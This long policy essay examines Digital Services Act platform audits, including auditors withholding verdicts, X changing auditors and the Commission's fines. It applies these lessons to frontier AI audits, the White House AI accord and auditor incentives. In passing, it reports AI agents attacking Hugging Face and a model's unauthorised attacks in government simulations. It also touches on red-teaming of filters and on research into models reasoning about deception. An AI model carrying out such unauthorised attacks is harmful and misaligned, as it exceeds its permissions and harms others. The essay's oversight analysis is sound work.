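Brundage and colleagues suggest timing checks according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. An auditor would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review events such as a major training run, a release or a serious incident when they happen. Software would continuously monitor the product's behaviour and settings. Information security and aviation already have versions of this, in which an organisation keeps its certificate only while it continues to meet the conditions.

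### A finding with an expiry condition

Some of METR's conclusions are already limited to certain models. METR (2026) reviewed an argument from Anthropic that covered only the risk from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model", so nobody can fairly cite the argument, or METR's view of it, as evidence about a more capable model. This limit is useful but incomplete, because someone has to decide which models are less capable, and a weaker model with access to more of the company's systems could be more dangerous than a stronger one.

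For the earlier example of a model that might help a novice make a pathogen, an auditor could write something more exact:

- Finding: two specialists spent 200 hours attacking the filters and obtained no substantial help with making a pathogen.
- Coverage: the public product, with the model and filter versions identified by hash. The finding excludes internal use and the versions for vetted customers.
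- Assurance: limited (AAL-1). The auditor relied on the developer's statement that the public receives no other version.
- Expiry: after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, loosens a filter, gives the model new tools or learns of a successful attack.
- After expiry: the developer marks the finding as lapsed wherever it has published it, until the auditor has checked what changed.

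The fixed date is necessary even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers keep finding new methods. Automatic monitoring would miss any method that nobody has added to the test.

Monitoring can detect when a filter gets worse if the auditor chooses a sensible threshold for the alarm. Suppose the filter blocked 99% of harmful requests from a large test collection during the audit. Each day, software sends it 1,000 requests drawn at random from that collection. If the filter blocks fewer than 980, the alarm goes off and the finding lapses. An unchanged filter would trigger the alarm by chance only about once every two years, while one that now blocks only 97% would usually trigger it on the first day. A threshold of 985 would cause a false alarm about every three weeks, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

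Deciding which changes are large enough that a finding no longer applies is harder when no single number measures them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for AI. If the developer decides, it will face the same temptation as a platform deciding whether a new feature is "critical". It could also divide a large change into ten small ones, none of which seems to need a review. The auditor can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one it audited instead of the previous one.

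## Audit opinions, refusals to give one, and what followed

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an auditor must give one of three verdicts on each duty or state that it cannot reach one. The company must respond publicly to any verdict below the best. In the first two rounds of audits, auditors often said they could not reach a verdict on duties that the European Commission was investigating, where readers had most reason to want one.

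### Three verdicts and a required answer

The European Commission's audit rules call the verdict on a single duty a "conclusion" and the verdict on all duties together an "opinion", although most people call both of them opinions. The verdict on a duty is:

- "positive" if the auditor has reasonable assurance that the company complied;
- "positive with comments" if it has the same assurance but wants to remark on the company's benchmarks, or to recommend improvements that do not affect the verdict;
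- "negative" if it has reasonable assurance that the company did not comply.

"Positive with comments" is therefore a full pass, but auditors have not always used it that way. In the audit report X published in 2024, FTI Consulting found X only "partly in compliance" with the duty to explain its moderation practices in its terms and conditions, yet rated X "positive with comments" on that duty.

When an auditor gives any verdict other than "positive" on a duty, the recommendations it attaches must be specific to that duty. If the auditor proposes steps towards compliance, it must also explain how they would affect its assessment. The company then accepts each recommendation, or justifies refusing it, in its implementation report.

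A single negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative. A company with 60 duties and an independent 98% chance of complying with each would therefore have about a 70% chance of a negative overall opinion. In its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), KPMG, which audits platforms itself, counted 19 negative overall opinions among 23 services in the second round. Negative opinions are so common that they reveal little about any one company.

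Verdicts on individual duties are more useful but hard to compare. The auditors of Wikipedia and Stripchat gave one verdict for each article of the law, and KPMG then applied that verdict to every duty within the article. This way of counting exaggerates the difference between Wikipedia, which had the highest share of negative verdicts, and Stripchat, which had a perfect score.

### The first verdicts on systemic risk

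Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert's review of the 19 first-round reports found mostly "positive" and "positive with comments" verdicts on these duties. Only X received a negative one. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors issued a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that they would give no verdict.

The results depended partly on how easy a duty was to check. Article 34(3) requires a company to keep the documents behind its risk assessment for at least three years, and nearly every service passed. X was again the exception, and FTI reached no conclusion because it could not confirm that X had created, indexed or kept the documents.

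FTI lacked evidence that should have been in X's own files. In the four disclaimers, by contrast, the auditors withheld their verdicts because of evidence that the Commission might hold.

### Why auditors stayed silent

The European Contact Group (ECG) is a coalition of accounting firms that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. According to Albert, its position paper advised that auditors should in many cases give no verdict on a duty that the Commission was already investigating.

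The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have documents the auditor has never seen, and these could change the verdict. EY used this reasoning to give no verdict on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's.

Albert sees liability as an unstated second reason. If an auditor finds a platform compliant and the Commission later finds a breach, the auditor could face a lawsuit or professional sanctions.

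Holznagel rejects the practice of skipping a duty because it is under investigation, which Article 37 of the DSA does not explicitly allow. Sensitive information is not a good reason to skip it, because the company can remove that information from the published version of the audit report. An auditor could cite a lack of cooperation, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel also says that companies have only a very limited right not to incriminate themselves, and that the auditors did not invoke it anyway. He adds that an audit should matter most where a regulator already suspects a breach.

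The auditors have a stronger legal argument than this list suggests. The Commission's audit rules allow an auditor to reach no conclusion if it cannot get reasonable assurance, as long as it explains why. The dispute is whether an open investigation is a good enough reason.

The possibility that the Commission holds evidence an auditor hasn't seen seems a weak reason to refuse an opinion. Reasonable assurance does not have to be absolute, and an auditor can never rule out that somebody else has better evidence. Unseen evidence might justify withholding a "positive" opinion, but it does not explain why an auditor would refuse to report a failure it has found itself. If an auditor finds that a platform never assessed how its recommender affects children, for example, nothing in the Commission's files is likely to turn that into compliance.

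It also does not explain why an auditor would skip the tests. Even without reaching a verdict, the auditor could publish what it tested and what happened, and let the Commission and the public draw their own conclusions.

### X replaces its auditor

The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, and FTI began its audit three months later. FTI still gave verdicts on the duties under investigation, and added that its audit was without prejudice to any proceedings by the EU's institutions.

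FTI's verdict on Article 34(2) was negative because X had not properly assessed how its recommenders, moderation, advertising and use of data contribute to risk. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, but did not produce it.

FTI also criticised X's treatment of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", a policy under which X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a safeguard. FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up added to the risk.

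FTI found X's safeguards under Article 35 ineffective. X did not measure how well they worked, had not adapted its algorithmic systems to reduce risk, and had weak age checks. Some of this criticism is still procedural. Without measurements, X could not show that a safeguard worked, but it may have worked anyway.

In its implementation report, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. Those reasons might justify postponing an expensive redesign that the Commission could later reject, but they are much less convincing as reasons not to measure whether safeguards work. X would need to do that on almost any reading of a law that requires "effective" measures.

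X then hired BDO for the second round. In the report X published in 2025, BDO gave no verdict on ten duties under investigation, including those on which FTI had given negative opinions. BDO said it could not plan its tests because it lacked sufficient documentation of the Commission's reasons for the investigation or the benchmarks behind it.

BDO labelled its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)" and wrote that it would have been "positive with comments" if not for the ten duties. The label is strange because the Commission's rules make an overall opinion negative only if at least one verdict is negative, and BDO had given none. In the same situation, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram issued no overall opinion.

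X's overall opinion was "negative" in both 2024 and 2025, but for unrelated reasons. FTI found breaches in 2024. BDO found none in 2025, but its overall opinion was still negative because it left ten duties unjudged. The overall opinions alone don't show this change.

BDO did not follow up on X's promises and refusals either. It wrote that it had not examined X's implementation report and gave no assurance on it. BDO did judge whether X had met its duty to respond to audits, but it gave no negative verdict on any duty, so X's refusal to act on FTI's recommendations did not count against the company.

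Albert suggests that X chose BDO because it could expect BDO to give no verdict on the awkward duties. The sequence of events is consistent with that motive but does not prove it. AliExpress also changed auditors that year, although its first auditor had given no verdict on its systemic-risk duties, and other EU audit laws require companies to change auditors periodically. Whatever X intended, it received an unfavourable verdict one year and no verdict the next, without having to show that it had fixed anything.

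### The second and third rounds

The table gives KPMG's figures for the systemic-risk duties in the second round, published in late 2025.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how the service's own systems contribute, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
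| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The 5% is a single service out of 23. It was not X, so at least one other auditor was now willing to give a negative verdict on systemic risk. But auditors still gave no verdict on about one service in six, mostly large social networks under investigation. KPMG also found that auditors wanted better documentation of how companies assess new products and features.

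Auditors were far more willing to criticise compliance with duties that had a clear test. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people promptly what it decided about their report and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative verdict on this duty, up from 15% the year before.

KPMG's main finding is that compliance improved, with negative verdicts falling from 11% to 6%. However, its percentages for the three verdicts add up to 100%, so they leave out duties without a verdict. BDO gave no verdict on duties where FTI had given X a negative one, which lowered the share of negative verdicts even if X had changed nothing. KPMG's figures do not show how much of the improvement came from this.

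Auditors can also withhold a verdict because they lack sufficient evidence. Zalando's auditor gave this reason, and Zalando had one of the highest shares of duties without a verdict. This implies some criticism of the company, which should be able to show that it complies. KPMG groups such cases with those caused by a Commission investigation under "unable to conclude", even though a company can fix gaps in its own records but cannot end an investigation.

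The third round has no full tally yet because some companies had not published their 2026 reports when Scott and Jahangir did their review on 1 December.

By December 2025, according to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed whether auditors may decline to give an opinion because of an investigation. The Commission wrote the audit rules and could settle the question by amending them. Its silence may have seemed convenient to everyone involved, because an auditor's opinion could embarrass both the auditor and the Commission if they disagreed.

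While auditors were withholding opinions because of the Commission's investigations, the Commission refused a request for access to X's risk assessment, arguing that disclosure could undermine the audit then under way. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was not convinced that this justified a general presumption against disclosure.

### What the Commission used against X

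On 5 December 2025, within weeks of the publication of BDO's report, the Commission fined X €120 million. This was its first decision that a company had broken the DSA, as eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports. The fine covered three breaches:

- X's "verified" checkmark misled users into thinking that X had meaningfully checked who was behind an account.
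- Its public repository of advertisements was neither properly searchable nor reliable.
- It obstructed researchers' access to public data.

BDO had given no verdict on any of these three duties. The decision did not cover X's systemic-risk duties, which the Commission was still investigating separately.

The European Commission used X's risk assessment as evidence about the checkmark in its *Commission Decision* (2025). X had acknowledged in the assessment that it knew of certain risks connected with verified status. The Commission held that X's response did not suggest it took them seriously.

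X objected that using risk assessments in this way creates bad incentives, presumably by discouraging candour. The Commission replied that ignoring the assessments would encourage companies to treat them as "a mere formality". It added that its several follow-up requests for information had given X the chance to answer its concerns.

Both incentives are real. The Commission at least criticised X for doing too little about a risk it knew of, which is worse than merely admitting a risk. But a company that never writes the risk down is harder to catch, so regulators need to specify what an assessment must contain rather than rely on companies to be candid.

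FTI's audit played a smaller part. The Commission quoted FTI's remark that the repository's search output was "overly challenging for the average user", which supported the Commission's view. Most of the other evidence on the repository came from the Commission's tests, experts it consulted and outside research.

This evidence also shows how much FTI missed when it passed the repository with comments. The Commission found that X made users wait 200 seconds for a search report that its systems could deliver in 15. In one study the Commission cited, a researcher took 250 random advertisements that X had shown to a group of French users between September 2023 and April 2024, during the period FTI audited. The researcher found only 58% of them in the repository. FTI could have run the same comparison using X's own records.

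The auditors had reason to fear contradicting the Commission. On 12 July 2024, six weeks before FTI finished its audit, the Commission announced its preliminary view that the repository broke the law. FTI disagreed, and X later used the audit's conclusions in its defence, but FTI's mistaken verdict did not protect X from the fine. The criticism FTI published was useful to the Commission, though.

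X also argued that other platforms' repositories had similar limits. The Commission answered that a company cannot excuse its own breach by pointing to another company's. This matters for auditors, who may be tempted to treat common practice as the standard when the law is vague.

### AliExpress, Meta and TikTok

The Commission's enforcement moved on to systemic risk in July 2026. Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, describes a €550 million fine on AliExpress for failing to assess and reduce the risks that illegal products pose to consumers. The Commission used the risk assessment as evidence and also judged its quality. It could not have relied on a verdict from AliExpress's first audit, because KPMG had not given one on these duties.

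The same month, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram are addictive by design and that TikTok had failed to provide safe accounts for minors. These findings are not rulings, and the companies can contest them or avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments, as Peers explains.

| Service | First-round verdict on systemic risk | What the Commission did later |
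|---|---|---|
| X | Negative on two duties | Fined it €120 million over other duties; risk investigation still open in December 2025 |
| AliExpress | None | Fined it €550 million over risk assessment and mitigation |
| Facebook and Instagram | None | Preliminary finding on addictive design |
| TikTok | None | Preliminary finding on minors' accounts |

All four services that received no audit opinion in the first round later faced a fine or an adverse preliminary finding. This is partly expected, because the Commission had reasons for investigating them. But anyone who looked to the audits for a warning about AliExpress found no opinion in November 2024 and had to wait 20 months for the Commission's answer.

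Audits have so far played a minor role in enforcement. The Commission mainly starts cases with formal requests for information. KPMG counted 58 such requests by the end of 2025, most often about systemic-risk assessment, and 15 of them led to investigations.

The Commission's orders are also harder to ignore than an auditor's recommendations. In August 2024, FTI recommended that X let people search its advertising repository across several EU countries at once. More than a year later, the Commission's decision still described a tool that searched one country at a time. The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the repository and researchers' access, threatened further penalties, and accepted X's plan in July 2026.

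The Commission had earlier accepted commitments from AliExpress that included a monitoring trustee, an outside body that checks whether the company keeps its promises. Implementation reports have no such check. KPMG found only limited evidence that platforms' fixes to their systems for handling reports of illegal content would last.

### A set verdict and a public answer for AI developers

Outside evaluators of AI models usually describe their findings in their own words, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's first sabotage report. These descriptions are more informative than a standard audit opinion such as "positive with comments", but harder to compare across developers. Anthropic had no duty to answer each of METR's criticisms in public or to send its answers to a regulator.

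Informal responses can work well, as when OpenAI quickly corrected the weakness SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI wanted to fix that problem, and a duty to respond matters most when a developer would rather not make changes.

AI audits should copy the fixed verdicts used in platform audits, with some changes. For each commitment in a developer's safety framework, the auditor would choose "met", "not met" or "no verdict", and list any suggestions separately so that nobody mistakes them for a partial failure. Instead of giving an overall opinion, the auditor would report how many commitments fell into each category, so that readers would notice if a developer left the cases with no verdict out of its success rate, as Meta did.

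The public answer is also worth copying. The developer would have a month to accept or refuse each recommendation, with reasons, and would send its answer to its regulator. The next auditor, even if newly hired, would report whether the developer had done what it promised. A new auditor would also have to list the previous auditor's unresolved findings and state whether each problem still exists. Under the DSA's audit rules, auditors should consider earlier audits when they plan their work, but BDO's report shows that this rule is not enough.

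The rules for AI audits should state that a regulator's investigation is not a sufficient reason for an auditor to give no verdict. If a regulator had started investigating OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an auditor that followed the ECG's advice could have declined to judge whether OpenAI isolates its agents properly, just when other companies needed to know. The rules should also require an auditor that lacks evidence to name what is missing, say whether the developer could have supplied it, and publish the results of the tests it did run.

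Lawmakers would also have to address auditors' liability, or auditors will find other reasons to withhold an opinion. FTI's statement that its audit did not prejudge any official proceedings is a useful model. Lawmakers could apply the same principle to every audit and protect auditors from claims based only on a regulator's later disagreement. Auditors would remain liable for careless work, such as declaring an advertisement repository compliant without checking whether the advertisements are in it.

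## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and what the auditor must know

An auditor has reason to avoid a harsh verdict, both because it could be sued and because the company is its customer. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a very large platform picks its own auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. Outside evaluators of AI models depend on developers in a similar way.

### How the fee can soften a verdict

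Pressure to be lenient starts before the audit, when a company can ask several firms for offers and find out how each would interpret an unclear duty. The firm that wins the contract wants to keep it, and perhaps to sell the client other work. During the audit, it has to settle dozens of doubtful points, such as whether three days is too long to answer a complaint. The lenient answer to each is easy to defend, and no single point seems worth losing a client over. Together, these answers can make the report much too favorable even if nobody lied.

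A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 a year, keeps 30% of that as profit and expects to hold the contract for five more years. The client is then worth $750,000 to it. If a negative verdict makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, the verdict costs the auditor $300,000 on average. A lenient verdict costs it nothing unless somebody finds out. If the chance of being caught is 2%, the penalty has to reach $15 million to cancel the gain. If the chance is 20%, $1.5 million is enough, so inspecting auditors' work can deter leniency as much as raising fines.

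Auditors can argue that their reputation is worth more than any single client, but this argument is weaker under the DSA than in financial auditing, where investors may distrust accounts signed by a firm known for leniency. Under the DSA, a platform needs an audit report to comply with the law, and the European Commission and the public have to read whichever report it has bought.

### The DSA's independence rules and the market they produced

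Article 37(3) of the DSA deals with the most obvious conflicts of interest. An auditing organisation must:

- be independent of the platform and any company connected to it;
- not have sold them non-audit services related to the matters audited in the 12 months before the audit, and promise not to for 12 months afterwards;
- not have carried out their DSA audits for more than ten years in a row;
- not accept a fee that depends on the result;
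- have proven expertise in risk management, and technical competence;
- have proven objectivity and professional ethics, based in particular on codes of practice or suitable standards.

These rules stop a firm from designing a platform's risk assessment and then auditing it. But no authority has to approve the platform's choice of auditor, and the platform may change auditors after an unfavorable audit, as X did.

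The rules also allow an auditor to do unrelated business with the company it audits. EY, which audited Facebook and YouTube under the DSA, has long audited the annual accounts of their parent companies, Meta and Alphabet. Deloitte, LinkedIn's DSA auditor, has done the same for LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft. If a firm in that position falls out with the client, it risks losing this other work as well as the DSA fee.

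According to Albert, three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and all but two of the 19 services kept their auditor for the second round. Both figures have innocent explanations, since few organisations can staff so large a review at short notice and a returning auditor already knows the client's systems. But when three firms do nearly all the work, their shared view of a difficult question quickly becomes normal practice. Their trade group's advice to give no verdict on duties under investigation spread this way.

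Albert notes that in November 2025 the UK regulator fined BDO, the firm X hired for its second audit, £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years. The case had nothing to do with X or the DSA, and it doesn't show that anything was wrong with BDO's report on X, but it illustrates why it is useful to have a supervisor examine auditors' evidence. The DSA creates no such supervisor for platform audits, so it is unclear who would notice if a platform's auditor had invented its test results.

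Before any platform had published an audit, Terzis and colleagues expected traditional audit firms to take over the market. They warned that these firms' "standardising grip" could suppress the more ambitious methods that researchers had developed, and that those methods could also be lost to subcontracting and tight deadlines. Traditional firms did conduct 17 of the 19 audits, and the first round's small samples and heavy use of documents are consistent with the warning. Other firms would not necessarily have done better, though. FTI Consulting was tougher on X than its competitors were on their clients, but it still passed an advertising repository that the Commission later found unlawful.

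The DSA also gives some powers to vetted researchers and trusted flaggers, whom the platform doesn't pay. Terzis and colleagues describe them as "audit-like" for this reason. They can criticise a platform without losing a contract, but they see much less than an auditor and cannot issue an audit opinion.

### Evaluators who depend on access

A large accounting firm that loses one platform as a client still has thousands of others, but so few companies build frontier models that an evaluator shut out by one of them loses access to a good part of what it studies. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

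This dependence exists even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. For example, Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of one of METR's reviews in 2026, which gave METR a reason to be tactful, whether or not METR acted on it. Some evaluators, such as Gray Swan, also earn money from developers. Nothing suggests that this has distorted Gray Swan's ranking of AI models, but readers should know about the payments.

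A developer that wants to convince people has a reason to put up with a tough evaluator, because praise from a tough evaluator is more convincing. But if a rule merely requires every developer to have an auditor, a developer that wants only to comply can look for the easiest one to work with.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists who signed: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

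1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, among other areas, and are meant to keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
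4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they accepted that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense.

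The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
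| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The September list named Musk's xAI, and the December list instead names SpaceX, another of his companies. The board meeting is less firm than the other items because the companies only "aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

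A company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump instead called the accord "morally binding". Stan points out that the accord also sets no date by which auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before its auditor had examined anything.

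Opinions differed on whether more should follow the accord. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

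Companies are to hire auditors a month before their standards for the audited controls are due. If an auditor spends January helping to write those standards, it will later be judging its own work. The standards are also internal, which raises the same problem as Meta's definitions. Unlike the DSA, the accord does not require a company to publish what its auditor finds.

Most of the safety frameworks SaferAI scored did not cover internal audit. The accord fills this gap, because its second layer includes a commitment to something close to an internal audit.

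### Who counts as an auditor

Desai's main complaint in *Schellman CEO* (2026) is that the accord does not say who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through reviews of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the largest risks. Customers might then take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

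Desai's article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. A-LIGN, another audit company, makes a similar appeal. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both companies would probably benefit from strict rules on qualifications. They are still right about the problem, since the accord describes the person to be hired only as an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Their remedy needs more caution, because a rule based on the credentials of existing audit companies could exclude a small non-profit such as METR, which has done much of the best work so far.

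The accord's lack of a conflict rule may soon matter. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) gives EY's advice to company boards on overseeing AI. A general article like this creates no conflict. But if an accounting firm helped a developer build its controls, the accord would let the firm audit them immediately, while the DSA's approach would bar it from doing so for a year.

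Illinois has gone further than the White House. Its governor signed an AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). The law, Senate Bill 315, requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, which the California and New York laws do not, as Edinger explains in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026).

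In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". This slightly overstates the problem, because evaluators, security firms and accountants can each already do part of the job, though hardly anyone can do all of it. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. The first DSA audits give reason to hope that AI auditors will copy only some of those firms' habits.

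### Five ways to change the incentives

The main proposals differ in how much control they take from the developer.

| Remedy | Who picks the auditor or tester | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor of auditors | The developer | The developer |
| Accreditation | The developer, from an approved list | The developer |
| Fixed terms | The developer, once every few years | The developer |
| Pooled payment | A regulator or independent fund | All developers, through a levy |
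| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers |

The model for a supervisor is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect firms that audit listed companies and to punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could withdraw a firm's accreditation. In the calculation above, its inspections would raise the chance that somebody notices a lenient audit. The supervisor would have to compete with developers and auditors to hire inspectors who understand frontier models, and it would usually find a bad audit only after people had relied on that audit.

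Accreditation screens auditors before an audit begins. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, so that a firm could qualify to audit security but not biology. This would answer much of Desai's criticism. But accreditation tests an auditor's ability, and a lack of ability was probably not why EY accepted Meta's definitions.

Under a fixed term, a developer might hire an auditor for four years, with no renewal and no dismissal unless a regulator agreed. The auditor could then give a harsh verdict in the second year without losing business from that developer. But there are so few developers that the auditor might still worry about putting off its next client. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between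 developers and auditors. Long waiting periods would make it harder to hire from a field with so few experts.

Pooled payment keeps developers from choosing their auditors or paying them directly. Every developer pays into a fund, and an independent body assigns the auditors and pays them a set fee. Ofcom's power to appoint a skilled person is already a partial version of this arrangement.

Good evidence for this remedy comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned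 auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment mattered by itself. It is also easier to measure pollution a second time than to recheck a judgement that a model gives "substantial help" to a novice. But much of an AI audit concerns facts that a second auditor could check, such as which tests the developer ran. The Gujarat method is more promising for those facts than another rule requiring auditors to be independent.

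Developers do not pay government institutes to test their models. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. In late 2024, when both were called AI Safety Institutes, they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes can consult officials with classified knowledge of weapons, which private auditors are unlikely to have.

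The institutes have relied on voluntary agreements for access, so a developer keeps some influence over them. Ministers may also dislike findings that embarrass a company they regard as a national asset. AISI has nevertheless published unwelcome results, including GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. Because the institutes mostly test models, somebody else would still have to check whether a developer kept its promises. They are therefore better suited to providing evidence for an auditor than to replacing one.

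### What each profession can check

An independent auditor can still lack the expertise an audit requires. FTI set a nonexistent language target for X's terms of service, a mistake a language teacher would have caught. A similar lack of expertise in an AI audit could leave a much larger error unnoticed.

Most of the questions in the pathogen example belong fairly clearly to one profession:

| Question | Who is best placed to answer it |
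|---|---|
| Did the developer vet every customer who has looser filters? | Accountants and other auditors of company controls |
| Did the developer record every serious incident and finish the promised repairs? | Accountants and other auditors of company controls |
| Would the developer notice banned users who return under new names? | Content-safety specialists |
| Did the testers bring out everything the model can do? | Machine-learning researchers |
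| Does success at the harmless stand-in predict success with a real pathogen? | Biologists |
| Could a thief copy the model's weights? | Security specialists |

Accountants can do more here than critics of the DSA audits might expect. To check how the company vets customers, an accountant would get a list of all accounts with looser filters directly from the company's systems, draw a random sample, and look for an application, an approval and a date for each, which requires no knowledge of biology. For incident records, the accountant would not only sample the official log but also start from customer complaints and engineers' repair requests and check whether each serious one was logged, because a sample drawn from the log cannot reveal missing incidents.

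Content-safety specialists have spent years dealing with people who try to get around rules, so they know that such people use code words, switch languages and open new accounts. They would think to ask what happens if someone splits a forbidden question into 20 harmless-looking ones and sends each from a different account. They can also write the codebook for sorting suspicious conversations and measure how often two reviewers agree. But neither they nor accountants can usually tell whether the 20 answers together make a working method.

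That requires a biologist, who may find that the answers leave out the hardest step. A machine-learning researcher has to judge whether a low score is due to the model or the test, and to recognise problems that no form would list. METR's question about whether training had penalised Opus 4 for reasoning about deception came from this kind of knowledge. These specialists have weaknesses too. Someone very good at breaking filters may never have had to prove that a list of customers was complete.

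Desai also wants both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and says that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. She points to a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the AI company AIUC. The service combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is a useful pattern, but it covers agents as products, not everything a frontier developer does internally.

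Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia where one organisation lacks the necessary skills, and the Commission's audit rules already allow a consortium to carry out a DSA audit. A joint team would also save the time of the scarcest specialists, since a biologist would not have to spend a week checking customer records. But, as Terzis and colleagues foresaw, the specialists' work could be diluted as it passes through subcontracts. For example, a large firm could bring in a biologist for the last two weeks, then reduce her objections to a sentence about "areas for improvement".

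The contract can prevent some of this by letting the specialists choose their own tests, having them sign the part of the report that covers their field, and requiring the lead auditor to print any disagreement. For example, the accountant might confirm that the developer ran its novice trial on schedule and reported every result, while the biologist concludes that the stand-in task was too unlike the real one for the trial to mean much. Both findings can be correct, and a reader who sees only the accountant's will think the model is safer than anyone has shown.

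## ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), making it the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Act. As a result, OpenAI, a frontier developer, will soon have to hire an auditor for its main product under rules written for platforms.

### The designation and when the duties begin

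The designation is based on OpenAI's own figure of 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) places that figure between those of the two search engines already on the list, Google Search (364 million) and Microsoft's Bing (119 million).

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". Under the DSA, the four months run from the day the Commission notifies the company. If it notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, they end on 31 December and the duties apply from the start of January 2027. News reports give different deadlines. PPC Land gives the end of December, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*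 gives the end of January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November, which is a month too early.

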